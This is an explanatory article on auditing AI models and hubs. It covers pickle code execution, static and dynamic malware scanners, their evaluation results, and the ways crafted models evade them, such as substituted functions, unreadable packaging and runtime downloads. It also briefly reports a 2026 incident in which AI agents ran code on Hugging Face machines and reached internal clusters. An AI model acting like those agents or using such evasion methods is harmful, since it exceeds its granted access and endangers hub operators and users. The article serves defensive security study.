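# Auditing AI models and model hubs whose behaviour depends on external components

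## What does it mean for a model's behaviour to depend on external components?

An AI model, in the narrow sense, is a set of numbers called weights. Training produces the weights, and they stay fixed until someone trains the model further. They run inside ordinary software, which usually brings in other parts: program code that determines how the weights combine, a template that turns a conversation into text the model can continue, and often a store of documents or a tool such as a search engine. An external component is any part outside the weights that affects the behaviour of the model or the computer running it.

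Auditors examine models before release, or before an organisation adopts one, to find out whether people can use them safely. They may read the files, put questions to the model, or run it in isolation and monitor the computer. Many external components can change after any of these checks. For example, if a model searches the web before answering medical questions, its answers next month will depend on what the web contains then, which auditors cannot determine by examining the weights. Changes to the web would not affect a model that answers from its weights alone, because those weights will be the same next month.

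### Hubs, repositories and revisions

People who run models on their own machines commonly get them from a model hub, a platform where people publish and download models. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) examined five hubs (Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub) and put the number of models on Hugging Face alone at around 2.1 million in January 2026. They consider manual review impractical because thousands more arrive every day. A hub doesn't have to store the models it offers. According to Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, PyTorch Hub collects only a short entry script for each model and leaves the model itself on GitHub, a general site for sharing code.

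Every model on Hugging Face has a repository, which is a folder of files together with the history of changes to them. According to Hugging Face's *Repositories*, these are Git repositories. Git is the system most programmers use to track versions. Whenever the owner saves a set of changes, Git records a new revision, or "commit", and gives it a 40-character identifier. The identifier is a hash, which is derived from the content by a fixed calculation, so different content gives a different identifier.

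A commit hash always identifies the same revision, but the branch name "main" refers to whichever revision is newest. Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* lists "main" as the default when a user names no revision. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, downloading by branch name overwrites the commit hash stored in a small text file on the user's disk with the latest one. Two people who run the same line of code a week apart can therefore get different files. Pinning, which means always loading one exact revision by its hash, prevents this.

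Hugging Face repositories keep a history, but Hugging Face also offers storage buckets, which its *Hub documentation* describes as mutable storage for files that don't need version control. If a model's code reads a file from a bucket, that file has no revision to pin.

### An invented repository

An example helps here, and an invented one avoids accusing anybody. Suppose a fictional company, Saltmarsh, publishes a chat model called Plover in the repository `saltmarsh/plover-7b`. The repository contains five files:

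- `model.safetensors` holds the weights, in a format that stores only arrays of numbers and cannot run code by design.
- `config.json` gives the number of layers, the size of the vocabulary and similar facts, and says where to find the model's code.
- `modeling_plover.py` is custom code, a Python file that defines a new kind of layer. (Real repositories usually put the configuration class in a second Python file. Plover keeps everything in one.)
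- `chat_template.jinja` is the chat template.
- `web_search.json` describes one tool, a web search, and gives the address of a search service that a different company runs.

As first published, nothing in the folder is malicious.

### What happens when someone loads it

Suppose a user loads Plover with Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, by calling `from_pretrained` with the repository's name. The library finds the commit that the name currently refers to, downloads the files and caches them on the user's disk. Siddiq and colleagues list this cache as one of the places where an attacker could swap a file, so the user's copy may have been altered even if the repository on the hub is clean.

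Next the library reads the configuration, which has a field that names the model class, the piece of program code used to build the network. If the field is missing, the library guesses the class from the repository's name. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, Transformers also takes the numerical precision of the weights from `config.json` unless the user chooses another. So editing this short text file can change how the network computes, even if the weights file stays the same.

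For a familiar architecture, the code comes from the Transformers library. Plover has a new kind of layer that the library does not contain, so its code has to come from the repository. This is the usual, legitimate reason for custom code. Siddiq and colleagues, who analysed around 45,000 repositories with such code, point out that without it every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand. The library imports `modeling_plover.py` only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option, which is off by default. Importing a Python file runs it with the same privileges as any other Python program on that machine. Hugging Face advises users to turn the option on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read.

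The `auto_map` entry in the configuration, which points to the custom code, includes the name of a repository, as the template in Hugging Face's *Customizing models* shows. That repository can be different from the one that holds the weights. In vLLM, another program for running models, the loading function in *dynamic module* takes `revision` and `code_revision` as separate settings. A user who pins only the weights may still load the newest version of the code.

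The library loads the weights only after these steps. It creates a network with random numbers, reads the trained weights from disk and replaces the random numbers with them. It uses the safetensors version if the repository has one. The older alternative is pickle, a Python format for saved objects, and opening a pickle file can run code.

When the user sends a message, the chat template formats the conversation for the model. A language model only continues a sequence of text, so the template converts the list of messages, including any system prompt (standing instructions on how the model should act), into one sequence with special markers for who is speaking. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models that started from the same base model, Mistral-7B, but learned different markers. Either would perform much worse with the wrong ones. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn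 is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

Templates can also contain conditions. The template for Alibaba's Qwen-3 models inserts an empty reasoning passage before the answer when a user switches reasoning off. The template for a related model, QwQ, opens a reasoning passage in every conversation, as Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* explains. These features are harmless, but they show how much a few lines of text outside the weights can affect a model's behaviour.

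Plover is now loaded, but it has not yet searched the web. When a user asks about something recent, the model writes a search query, and the surrounding software sends it to the search company and adds the returned text to the model's input. This happens for every such question for as long as anyone uses the model.

### Behaviour as a function of its parts

Some notation makes the auditor's problem easier to state. Let w stand for the weights, c_t for the code and configuration at time t (with templates, prompts and adapters included), d_t for the data the system retrieves, and u_t for the tools it can call. The behaviour at time t is then

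B(w, c_t, d_t, u_t)

where B gives, for each input, the probabilities of the possible outputs, together with anything the software does to the computer. The weights carry no time subscript because a weights file that nobody edits stays the same.

An audit at time 0 examines only B(w, c_0, d_0, u_0), but a user at time t gets B(w, c_t, d_t, u_t). The audit's findings carry over if c, d and u have not changed, or if the auditor has some reason to think the changes make no difference.

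Such a reason has to be a claim about a whole set of circumstances. Let S be a set of combinations (c, d, u), and suppose the auditor can show that B(w, c, d, u) is acceptable for every combination in S. The finding then holds at time t as long as (c_t, d_t, u_t) lies in S. For code, S usually has one member, the exact files that the auditor read, and comparing hashes shows whether the user has the same files. For web pages, S would have to include almost anything anyone might publish. Auditors can only sample from such a set, so they get a failure rate on their sample, which is much weaker than a guarantee.

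The notation is also a simplification, because the retrieved data depends on the question as well as the time. Plover writes its own search queries, so two people who ask different questions in the same minute get different pages. In practice, d_0 means the pages returned for the auditor's own test questions, which are a tiny part of what the search service could have returned even on the day of the audit.

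The terms also interact. Suppose Saltmarsh adds a line to the template that tells the model to prefer search results over what it learned in training. The line looks reasonable, but a web page with a false claim that might have had little effect under the old template may now mislead the model. An auditor who checks the template and the model's handling of bad pages separately can approve both without ruling out this problem.

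The weights w are constant only for someone who holds the file. The provider of a model served over a network can replace the weights without telling anyone, so w needs a subscript as well.

### When each component becomes fixed

A component's binding time is the point at which its content becomes fixed. This can happen when the publisher packages the model, when a user loads it, or while it runs. Binding time determines whether an auditor could have seen the content, and whoever controls the component could alter it afterwards. The table lists the binding time and controller for the usual components.

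| Component | Term | Binding time | Who controls it | Can a file hash fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | w | Packaging | The publisher | Yes, if the user has the file |
| Adapter (a small file of extra weights that modifies a base model) | c | Packaging, or loading if it comes separately | The adapter's publisher, often someone other than the base model's | Yes |
| Custom code | c | Loading, or packaging if the user pins it | The owner of the repository that holds the code | Yes for the file, no for anything the code downloads |
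| Chat template | c | Loading, or packaging if the user pins it | The publisher, unless the user substitutes another | Yes for the text, no for the settings the user passes in |
| System prompt | c | Running, at the start of each conversation | Whoever deploys the model | Yes for a constant text, no for one that software assembles afresh |
| Retrieval index (a stored collection of documents that the system searches) | d | Running, at each update of the index | The operator, and anyone who can add documents | Yes for one snapshot |
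| Web search | d | Running, at each query | The search company and the authors of the pages | No |
| Tool | u | Running, at each call | The tool's developer, or whoever hosts it | Yes for a local program, no for one on someone else's server |
| Remote service | u | Running, at each call | The service's operator | No |

Pinning makes a component bind earlier. Custom code from "main" binds when the user loads it, after the audit. If the user loads the same code from a named commit, it was already fixed when Saltmarsh published that commit, so the auditor could have read it. A live web search cannot be pinned, only replaced with a stored copy of pages.

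A single feature can belong to several rows. The description of Plover's search tool is in the repository; it belongs to c, and a hash can pin it. The search service that the tool calls belongs to u, and the pages it returns belong to d. An auditor who reports having "checked the search tool" may have checked only one of these, and the hash of `web_search.json` will match for years while the service and the pages change daily.

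### Harm to the computer and harm from the answers

People who discuss auditing a model often conflate two questions: whether the package harms the computer that loads it, for instance by stealing passwords, and whether the model's output is harmful or wrong.

Different communities work on each. Siddiq and colleagues study the safety of the computer, considering attackers who upload a doctored copy of a popular model, take over a trusted publisher's account, or tamper with files on the way to the user. Digregorio and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to run code on the victim's machine. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) reviews ways to test the model itself, including adversarial questioning and searches for hidden triggers inside the network. It also discusses security at length, but in order to protect the evaluation from threats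 such as theft of the model.

An auditor who finds that a repository is safe to run has learned little about whether its model gives good answers, and the reverse is also true. A repository containing only safetensors weights and a plain configuration can leave the computer unharmed and still give dangerous medical advice. An excellent, truthful model can pass every test of its answers even though the code in its repository copies the user's passwords to a stranger. The two questions also require different kinds of evidence. One malicious line in `modeling_plover.py` is enough to reject the package, but a chat model always gives some wrong answers, so the auditor has to estimate how many there are and how bad they are.

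The choice of file format doesn't settle whether a model is safe for the computer that loads it. Digregorio and colleagues examined loading mechanisms that their makers advertise as secure and found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which allowed a crafted model to run arbitrary code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a popular library for building neural networks. They conclude that no file format can guarantee safe loading, though their finding concerns formats that can carry a complete model. A format that carries only weights, such as safetensors, avoids the problem by leaving out the description of the network. For Plover, that description comes from `modeling_plover.py` instead, so the risk moves to that file.

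The two questions overlap when a model uses custom code or tools. Custom code belongs to both, since the file that could steal passwords also computes the model's answers. Tools do too, because once a model can run commands or send email, a bad output may harm the same computer that passed an earlier safety check.

### What an auditor can get at

How much an auditor can find out depends on their access to the system, which Tlaie and Farrell divide into four levels. Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the activity of some artificial neurons. De facto white-box access lets the auditor run any process on the system indirectly, but not copy the weights. White-box access gives the auditor full access.

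This scale mostly measures how much of w the auditor can inspect. Tlaie and Farrell argue that deeper access reveals harmful capabilities however the model is deployed, which would avoid the problem that behaviour varies with context. The argument is good for capabilities stored in the weights, but it does not cover errors that come from outside. If Plover reads a false page and repeats it, the weights contain no false belief for an auditor to find. They contain only a tendency to rely on what pages say, which any model that uses search results needs to some degree. Tlaie and Farrell acknowledge that the same model can behave very differently from one application to another.

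When a model depends on external components, it is more useful to ask which parts of the system the auditor can access. Some auditors can access only the outputs of a running product. These outputs reflect all the components acting together, including live search results, so the auditors cannot tell which component caused a bad answer. If the answer changes a week later, they cannot tell whether the cause was new weights, a new prompt or a new web page.

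An auditor with the files and weights can do much more with c, such as read the code, compare hashes, and run the model with different templates. Anyone who downloads Plover has this access, but the download does not include the search service. The auditor must either call the live service or substitute stored pages, and an auditor who substitutes pages has chosen d and u rather than observed them. Deeper access therefore does not guarantee wider coverage, since a tester who cannot see the internals can come across a bad page that an expert with the full weights on an offline machine will never encounter.

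An auditor can learn the most from the running system together with its logs. Logs can record which commit the system loaded, which queries it sent, what came back and which tools it called, so they show the combinations (c_t, d_t, u_t) that users encountered. They also contain private conversations, so companies are reluctant to share them. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* takes an AI system's user log as its first example of something to audit, and describes the usual ways to grant access. Most commercial systems cannot release the data openly. With on-site access, the auditor visits a secure building, where the owner's staff typically run the analysis and decide what the auditor can take away. OpenMined favours its own software, PySyft, in which the auditor writes code against a mock copy of the data and the owner reviews the code before running it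 on the real data. The owner can still refuse any question. The remaining option, an interface built for auditors, takes less work per question but limits them to the questions its designers foresaw. If such an interface for Plover left out the text of retrieved pages, an auditor could count the searches but not see what the model had read.

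## What can a scan of a model's files detect?

A scan is a form of static review in which software examines a model's files without running them. Scans are quick enough for a hub to repeat whenever someone changes a repository. Most look for code that could harm the computer, and they don't assess the model's answers.

### Why opening a pickle can run code

Many scanners focus on pickle because almost all the malicious models researchers have found on Hugging Face use it, according to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025).

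Pickle can save nearly any Python object, and rebuilding some objects takes more than copying values back into memory. A pickle file therefore contains a sequence of instructions, which a small interpreter inside Python carries out in order. Most instructions only create numbers, text or lists and put them on a stack, a pile of values that later instructions can use. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* identifies three dangerous instructions. `GLOBAL` and `STACK_GLOBAL` import a function or class by name, and `REDUCE` calls a function with arguments from the stack.

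Legitimate models use these instructions too. Suppose a library keeps its weights in an object that only one of the library's own functions can rebuild. When Python saves the object, it writes the function's name and arguments into the file, and when it loads the file, it calls that function. Python doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with models, so a file can instead name one that runs operating-system commands. A pickle can't define a new function, but this restriction offers little protection because the pickle can call Python's built-in function `exec`, which runs any Python code passed to it as text.

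All this happens while the file loads, before the model produces any output. The `trust_remote_code` option doesn't prevent it, because that option controls separate Python files.

Safer formats have not replaced pickle. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in about 45% of them. Repositories that offered only pickle had more than 400 million downloads a month in total.

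### Four ways to look for harmful code

Software can list a pickle's instructions without running them, and Python includes a module that does this. Deciding which instructions are harmful is harder.

The simplest approach is to collect the names that a file imports and raise an alert if any of them is on a list of forbidden functions. This misses any harmful function that isn't on the list. Hugging Face's import scan works roughly this way. It shows the imports beside each pickle file and highlights suspicious ones, but Hugging Face warns that it maintains its lists on a best-effort basis and that the scan is not foolproof.

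Signatures are patterns of text or bytes taken from known malware. Antivirus programs use them, as does YARA, a tool that lets analysts write their own patterns. Signatures work well against copied code but are much less useful against code that nobody has seen before. Attackers do copy code. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a malicious model whose code resembled that of a model the security company JFrog had already exposed.

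A scanner can also trace data through a program, a technique called taint analysis. The analyst names sources, such as a function that reads system information, and sinks, such as a function that sends data over the network. The scanner then looks for a path from a source to a sink. Either function alone may be harmless, but a program that sends system information to an unknown server is probably harmful.

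Zhao and colleagues combined these three methods in a system called MalHug. It ran for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a financial technology company, and covered 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets. They found 91 malicious models and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. Of the models, 76 used pickle or a close relative and 15 used custom layers in Keras. Some of the code came from researchers' demonstrations and did no direct harm.

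These results date from mid-2024, when the hub was about a third of its present size. MalHug found roughly one malicious model in 7,800, but Zhao and colleagues could not estimate how many it missed because they had no reliable set of known malicious models to test against.

### Lists of permitted functions

The fourth approach is to list the functions a file may use and refuse everything else. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has used such a loader, the weights-only unpickler, by default since November 2024. Its built-in list is short, and some legitimate models need functions that are not on it. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle files contained a model that this loader would refuse. Some libraries turn the loader off so that their models keep working.

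Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to write separate lists for each kind of model, one of the things a file may import and one of the functions it may call. It analyses the source code of the library the model belongs to, starting from the definition of the model's class. It then follows the types of the class's attributes, and the types of their attributes, until it finds no new types. For the 16 libraries in their test, the import list had between 767 and 1,816 entries and the function list between 61 and 64.

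A replacement for Python's pickle module then enforces both lists while the file loads. If the file contains an import that isn't allowed, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only when the program tries to use it. Many models contain leftover training records that aren't needed for answering questions, so these models still load without trouble.

Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with the weights-only unpickler and with ModelScan, a scanner that uses a list of forbidden functions.

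| Tool | Type of list | Malicious files stopped or flagged (of 84) | Benign models refused or flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden | 75 | 16 |
| Weights-only unpickler | Permitted, the same for every library | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Permitted, written for each library | 84 | 51 |

(The paper is inconsistent about ModelScan's false alarms: the results table has 16, but a passage in the text reports none.)

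The permitted lists stopped every malicious file, but PickleBall also refused about a fifth of the benign models. Of the 51 refused models, 44 came from two related image-recognition libraries, YOLOv5 and YOLOv11. Models from these libraries often refer to the same function by different names, which is probably fixable. PickleBall loaded every model from eleven of the other libraries, including all 76 from the most downloaded one.

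I would put less weight on the perfect score against malicious files.

Earlier scanners had found 82 of the 84 on Hugging Face, so the sample is weak evidence about files that scanners overlook. Even if the sample were random, zero misses in 84 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. Permitted functions might also be harmful when combined in an unforeseen way, although Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack.

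### What the hubs check

Hugging Face runs several scanners. Each commit triggers an antivirus scan of the repository's files with ClamAV, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. ClamAV originally covered only conventional malware, but its developer, Cisco, has added detection of threats specific to AI models. The import scan covers pickle files. Hugging Face also lists a scan for secrets, such as passwords left in a file, and scanners from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. Since October 2025, file pages have shown results from the malware-analysis service VirusTotal, as VirusTotal (2025) announced.

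Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners go beyond a list of imports. Protect AI's scanner covers Keras as well as pickle, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on it, and *4M Models Scanned*, by Protect AI, reports that the company has incorporated more than 200 reports from outside researchers into its rules. JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds in a model file because, as Hugging Face has observed, such code is not always malicious.

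Using more scanners also leads to more disagreement between them. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* explains that Hugging Face may label a model dangerous when JFrog's product, Xray, does not, and vice versa. A missing label is ambiguous because the file may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

The other hubs do much less. The table shows what Siddiq and colleagues found in the hubs' documentation and public code as of October 2025.

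| Hub | Review before publication | Automated malware scan | Warnings about custom code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | None by people | Yes | On the model's page |
| ModelScope | None | None documented | Only after download |
| OpenCSG | None, apart from optional content moderation | None documented | None documented |
| OpenMMLab | Maintainers review every contribution | None documented | None documented |
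| PyTorch Hub | None | None documented | A prompt asks whether the user trusts the repository |

A hub may run checks that it doesn't document, but Siddiq and colleagues found no hub that fully isolates custom code while a model loads. They also note that Hugging Face's "verified" badge confirms an organisation's identity, not the security of its files.

In July 2026, AI agents used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's hub, and from there reached several internal clusters, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with public models. It closed the two routes that the dataset had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, and tightened its internal controls and alerts. These repairs protect Hugging Face's own computers. The disclosure mentions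 no change to the scanning of uploaded models, and *Malware Scanning* still described the same antivirus check at the end of July.

### Custom code on five hubs

Plover's custom code is a plain Python file, so a scanner that checks only pickle files will skip it. Siddiq and colleagues measured how common such code is and what ordinary code-checking tools find in it. They counted a repository if it had the hub's tag for custom code or contained a file with a usual name for such code, such as one starting with `modeling_`. On OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library, they counted every repository.

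This gave around 45,000 repositories, containing 128,487 Python files. Many of those files never run when a model loads, so Siddiq and colleagues traced which functions call which, starting from the files that the loading software opens first. They kept the 67,009 files that loading could reach. (Python can decide what to call while it runs, so the trace may have missed some.)

They then ran four tools. Bandit looks for risky habits in Python code, Semgrep matches patterns of insecure code, CodeQL follows data through a program, and YARA searches for malware signatures. The last four columns show the share of repositories with custom code in which each tool found something.

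| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% | 6.98% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% | 0.39% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% | 6.26% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.00% | 12.50% | None | 75.00% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.15% | 38.46% | None | 11.53% |

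These are rates of alerts, many of which are not evidence of malicious code. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's alerts concerned `assert`, an ordinary statement that stops a program when a condition fails. Over 98% of CodeQL's alerts were for comparing secrets in a way that might leak information through timing. About 83% of YARA's matches were for the signature of a 3D graphics format. Semgrep's alerts were more serious, since most of the weaknesses it classified involved loading untrusted data unsafely, but this can also result from careless programming.

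Bandit reported 3,803 unsafe downloads from the hub in the Hugging Face code. These alerts matter more here than their severity rating suggests, because code that downloads a file without checking its integrity can pass a scan and later load different content.

Siddiq and colleagues also tried ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit, the kind of malware scanners that Hugging Face uses on uploads. None flagged any of the code that runs when a model is loaded. This is weak evidence that the code is clean, because these tools mainly look for malicious content inside saved model files and don't analyse the surrounding Python code. The general code checkers raised thousands of alerts, but most weren't about malice. The study therefore doesn't establish how many of the repositories are malicious.

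Because malicious models are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alerts false. A scanner that caught every malicious model and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would raise about 7,150 alerts on MalHug's 705,991 models, 91 of which are malicious. Just over 1% of those alerts would be genuine.

### Whether users understand the warnings

When a scan can't show whether code is safe, the user has to decide whether to trust it. Siddiq and colleagues read about 600 developer discussions of the trust settings, mostly GitHub issues and proposed code changes. Some developers thought that `trust_remote_code` only allowed the library to load descriptive data, not to run code. Others thought that pinning a revision also turned on trust, or that turning on trust also pinned a revision. Many just wanted their model to load, and complained that the option failed on some platforms or library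 versions.

Two researchers chose which discussions were relevant, and a senior colleague settled the cases they disagreed on. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, meaning they achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The misunderstandings are real, but the sample can't show how common they are among users, because it depends heavily on judgement and consists of people who posted about the setting.

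### Three reasons why scans miss things

Each scanner can read only some file formats. PickleScan reads only pickle files, while MalHug also reads TensorFlow and Keras files. JFrog lists nine file types for Xray, and a chat template stored as a separate file is not among them. A scanner finds nothing in a file it can't read, and a careless report may present that as a clean result. This problem is the easiest to fix, since someone can write a reader for the missing format.

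A harder problem is that many functions are harmless or harmful depending on their arguments. Python's `getattr` looks up part of an object by name, which could be a model's layer size or a function that deletes files. It accounted for 91.2% of the calls that MalHug's first filter flagged as risky, and Zhao and colleagues found no malicious use among them. A scanner that forbids `getattr` would raise many false alarms, but one that permits it may miss an attack. JFrog gives an example of such a false alarm: scanners on Hugging Face marked a harmless test file as unsafe, even though it was named to indicate that any detection would be a false positive. Tracing the arguments helps, unless the program computes them only while it runs.

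Finally, the harmful content may not be in the file. Of the nine malicious files that ModelScan missed in the PickleBall comparison, three loaded further content while running, five used functions missing from ModelScan's list, and ModelScan stopped reading the last one too soon. A better reader or a longer list can reveal that a program will fetch something, but to check that content the scanner would have to fetch it too, and it might not receive the same content as the user. Anyone who knows how a scanner works can also try to write files that avoid its rules.

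### Why no scanner can always be right

Better engineering would reduce these errors, but no scanner can be right about every possible program. This follows from Rice's theorem, published in 1953. If a question about what a program does when it runs has the answer yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer it correctly for all programs.

The reasoning is easier to follow with an example. Suppose someone had a perfect detector of programs that steal passwords. Take any harmless calculation, and write a program that first completes the calculation and then steals the passwords. The program is a thief only if the calculation eventually finishes, so the detector's verdict would also reveal whether it finishes. But Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every calculation. The perfect detector therefore can't exist. (Strictly, the theorem concerns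 computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, but far too many to check.)

Python makes the practical problem worse because a variable can hold different types of object at different times, and a program can add new parts to an object while it runs. Kellas and colleagues say that PickleBall's analysis can therefore permit functions a model doesn't need and leave out ones it does.

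Scanning is still useful. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that always gives an answer and is always right, but a scanner can leave some cases undecided. A hub could reject any code that its scanner can't analyse and ask the publisher to simplify it. Permitted lists similarly exclude some harmless models to avoid admitting dangerous ones. Safetensors avoids the problem because its files can contain only numbers, so there is no program to judge. The theorem is also about all possible programs, while an auditor usually has a particular one, which may be short enough to read in full.

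### Scanning Plover

Suppose Saltmarsh uploads Plover to Hugging Face and all the scans finish. The antivirus finds no known malware in the five files. `model.safetensors` contains no pickle instructions, so the import scan has nothing to list.

An auditor then runs Bandit on `modeling_plover.py` and gets a dozen alerts about `assert` and one about a download without a fixed revision. The auditor can dismiss the `assert` alerts after a quick look. The download needs more attention, because the file it fetches affects the model and isn't in the folder. Saltmarsh could fix this by pinning the download.

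The auditor also has to read `config.json`, even though it contains no code. If its `auto_map` entry names a second repository, the scan of `modeling_plover.py` will have checked a file that the library never loads.

`chat_template.jinja` passes as well. It would still pass if Saltmarsh added the instruction to prefer search results, because the instruction is ordinary English and matches no malware signature. A scanner could compare the search company's address in `web_search.json` with a list of known malicious sites, but even if the address is legitimate, the scan would reveal nothing about the pages the service will return.

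## What does running a model in isolation add?

Dynamic analysis means running a model on an isolated computer and recording what it does. Analysts look for harmful effects instead of harmful code. Code can be written in endless ways, but a program can only open a file, contact another computer or start another program by making a request to the operating system, known as a system call, and Linux has only a few hundred kinds of system call. For instance, many Python functions can run a command, but on Linux nearly all of them lead to the same system call, `execve`. An attacker who rewrites the code to get past a scanner usually leaves the system calls unchanged.

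### How ModelShield works

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, a system that runs models on Linux, records each run, and searches the recording for harmful behaviour.

ModelShield runs each model in one of five ready-made Python environments, each with different machine-learning libraries. Building a separate environment for every model would take too much time and storage, and many models don't declare which packages they need. To choose an environment, ModelShield reads the model's configuration and compares the file's extension with 36 supported formats. Some extensions, such as `.bin`, are ambiguous, so it also checks the file's first bytes.

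Some code runs only when the model processes an input, so ModelShield also generates one. The configuration usually shows what kind of input the model needs, such as random pixels for an image model or a sequence of tokens (word fragments) for a text model. If it doesn't, ModelShield uses the library's defaults or guesses from the folder's name.

It then loads and runs the model in a separate process, with limits on computing time and memory. Meanwhile, small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, record the system calls and their arguments. These programs are invisible to the model, and the recording survives if the model crashes.

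Loading a single model can produce thousands of system calls, most of which come from the machine-learning library, the graphics software or Python itself. To find the relevant ones, ModelShield wraps the library's functions for loading and running models. When one of these functions starts, the wrapper labels the current thread, which is one line of execution within a program. The monitor attaches that label to every system call from the thread and to any process the thread starts. This removes background activity, but the library's own work during loading gets the same label as the model's instructions, because both run on the same thread.

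The remaining separation depends on 195 patterns, each a sequence of steps. In one pattern for stolen credentials, a program opens a private key file, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data. To match, the program must read the file it opened, send the data through the connection it made, and send about as many bytes as it read, allowing for encoding. Without these conditions, ModelShield could raise an alarm about a harmless model that reads a network settings file and separately downloads its weights. To avoid similar false alarms, it generally ignores a program that reads a sensitive file if nothing harmful follows.

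Patterns cover only behaviour that somebody has thought of. Ali and Case therefore used GPT-5.5, a language model, to review recordings from 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed. GPT-5.5 found one model that ran a hidden command, and Ali and Case added a pattern for it. GPT-5.5 also classified a harmless model as malicious with high confidence.

### The comparison on 336 files

Ali and Case tested ModelShield on the files from the PickleBall comparison. They compared it with static scanners, including Fickling, which takes pickle files apart, and with DynaHug, another system that runs models. Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026) present DynaHug in *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*.

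| Tool | Method | Malicious files found (of 84) | Benign files flagged (of 252) | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | Dynamic | 47 | 0 | 100% |
| PickleScan | Static | 79 | 16 | 83% |
| ModelScan | Static | 75 | 16 | 82% |
| ModelAudit | Static | 82 | 91 | 47% |
| DynaHug | Dynamic | 84 | 252 | 25% |
| Fickling | Static | 2 | 252 | 1% |

ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 malicious files, far more than most of the static tools. With no false alarms in 252 files, its true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence, which would mean tens of thousands of false alarms on a hub the size of Hugging Face.

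Fickling's result probably depends on its version or on how Ali and Case ran it. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) tested an older version on almost the same files and found 96 false alarms and no misses.

### Whether harmless payloads should count as misses

Ali and Case looked into each of the 37 misses.

| What happened | Files |
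|---|---|
| The code ran without a harmful effect | 23 |
| The code needed packages that the environment lacked | 5 |
| The code used functions or programs that exist only on Windows | 4 |
| The code failed because of an error or a missing file | 4 |
| The file contained no malicious code and had the wrong label | 1 |

Of the 23 files in the first row, 16 only printed a message. Four wrote files to harmless places, under names such as `YOUAREHACKED.txt`. One stopped at a debugger prompt and waited for input.

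Digregorio and colleagues' system, RE-MOAT, also runs models, but it raises an alert about any action that isn't on a list of permitted actions. To write the lists, they ran about 1,600 models, recorded what each library did while loading or running them, and checked every new kind of action by hand. Models that use the same library behave so similarly that each list needed only 4 to 21 entries.

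The researchers decided that 21 of the malicious files, most of which only printed a message, could not harm a computer, and relabelled them as benign. RE-MOAT then missed no malicious files. Under the original labels, it missed those 21, or 26% of the malicious files. The relabelling made the static tools look worse, because their detections of these files now counted as false alarms. ModelScan's false alarms rose from 16 to 35.

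Whether a tool is wrong to pass a file that prints "hello" depends on the decision being made. For a user who only wants to avoid damage, the tool has made no mistake. A hub has more reason to care, since weights don't need to print anything. Somebody has put code in the file, perhaps to find out whether it would run, and the hub may want to look at what else that account has uploaded. A static scanner is better for this purpose.

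Malicious files that need Windows or a missing package should count towards the score, because they could work on many users' computers. Ali and Case counted their nine such files as misses. Digregorio and colleagues excluded three Windows files before they calculated RE-MOAT's score, so it is higher than it would be for a hub with Windows users. If we leave out only the harmless, broken and mislabelled files from Ali and Case's test, ModelShield found 47 of the remaining 56 malicious files, or 84%. It found the other five Linux files after Ali and Case installed the missing packages, which raises the figure to 93%.

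### Attacks that scanners miss

The best evidence for dynamic analysis comes from attacks designed to avoid scanners. Ali and Case collected 29 published variants of these attacks. Some replaced a forbidden function with an equivalent one, some used packaging that scanners can't open, and four misused ordinary functions of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. ModelShield detected all 29, while ModelAudit, the best of the static tools, detected 19. Ali and Case didn't count ModelAudit's alerts on the four TensorFlow attacks because it raised identical alerts on benign models.

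The attacks in the test differed much more in how they were hidden than in what they did. The 25 variants that didn't involve TensorFlow were all written to read a private key, so they are a weak test of whether ModelShield would detect an unfamiliar kind of harm.

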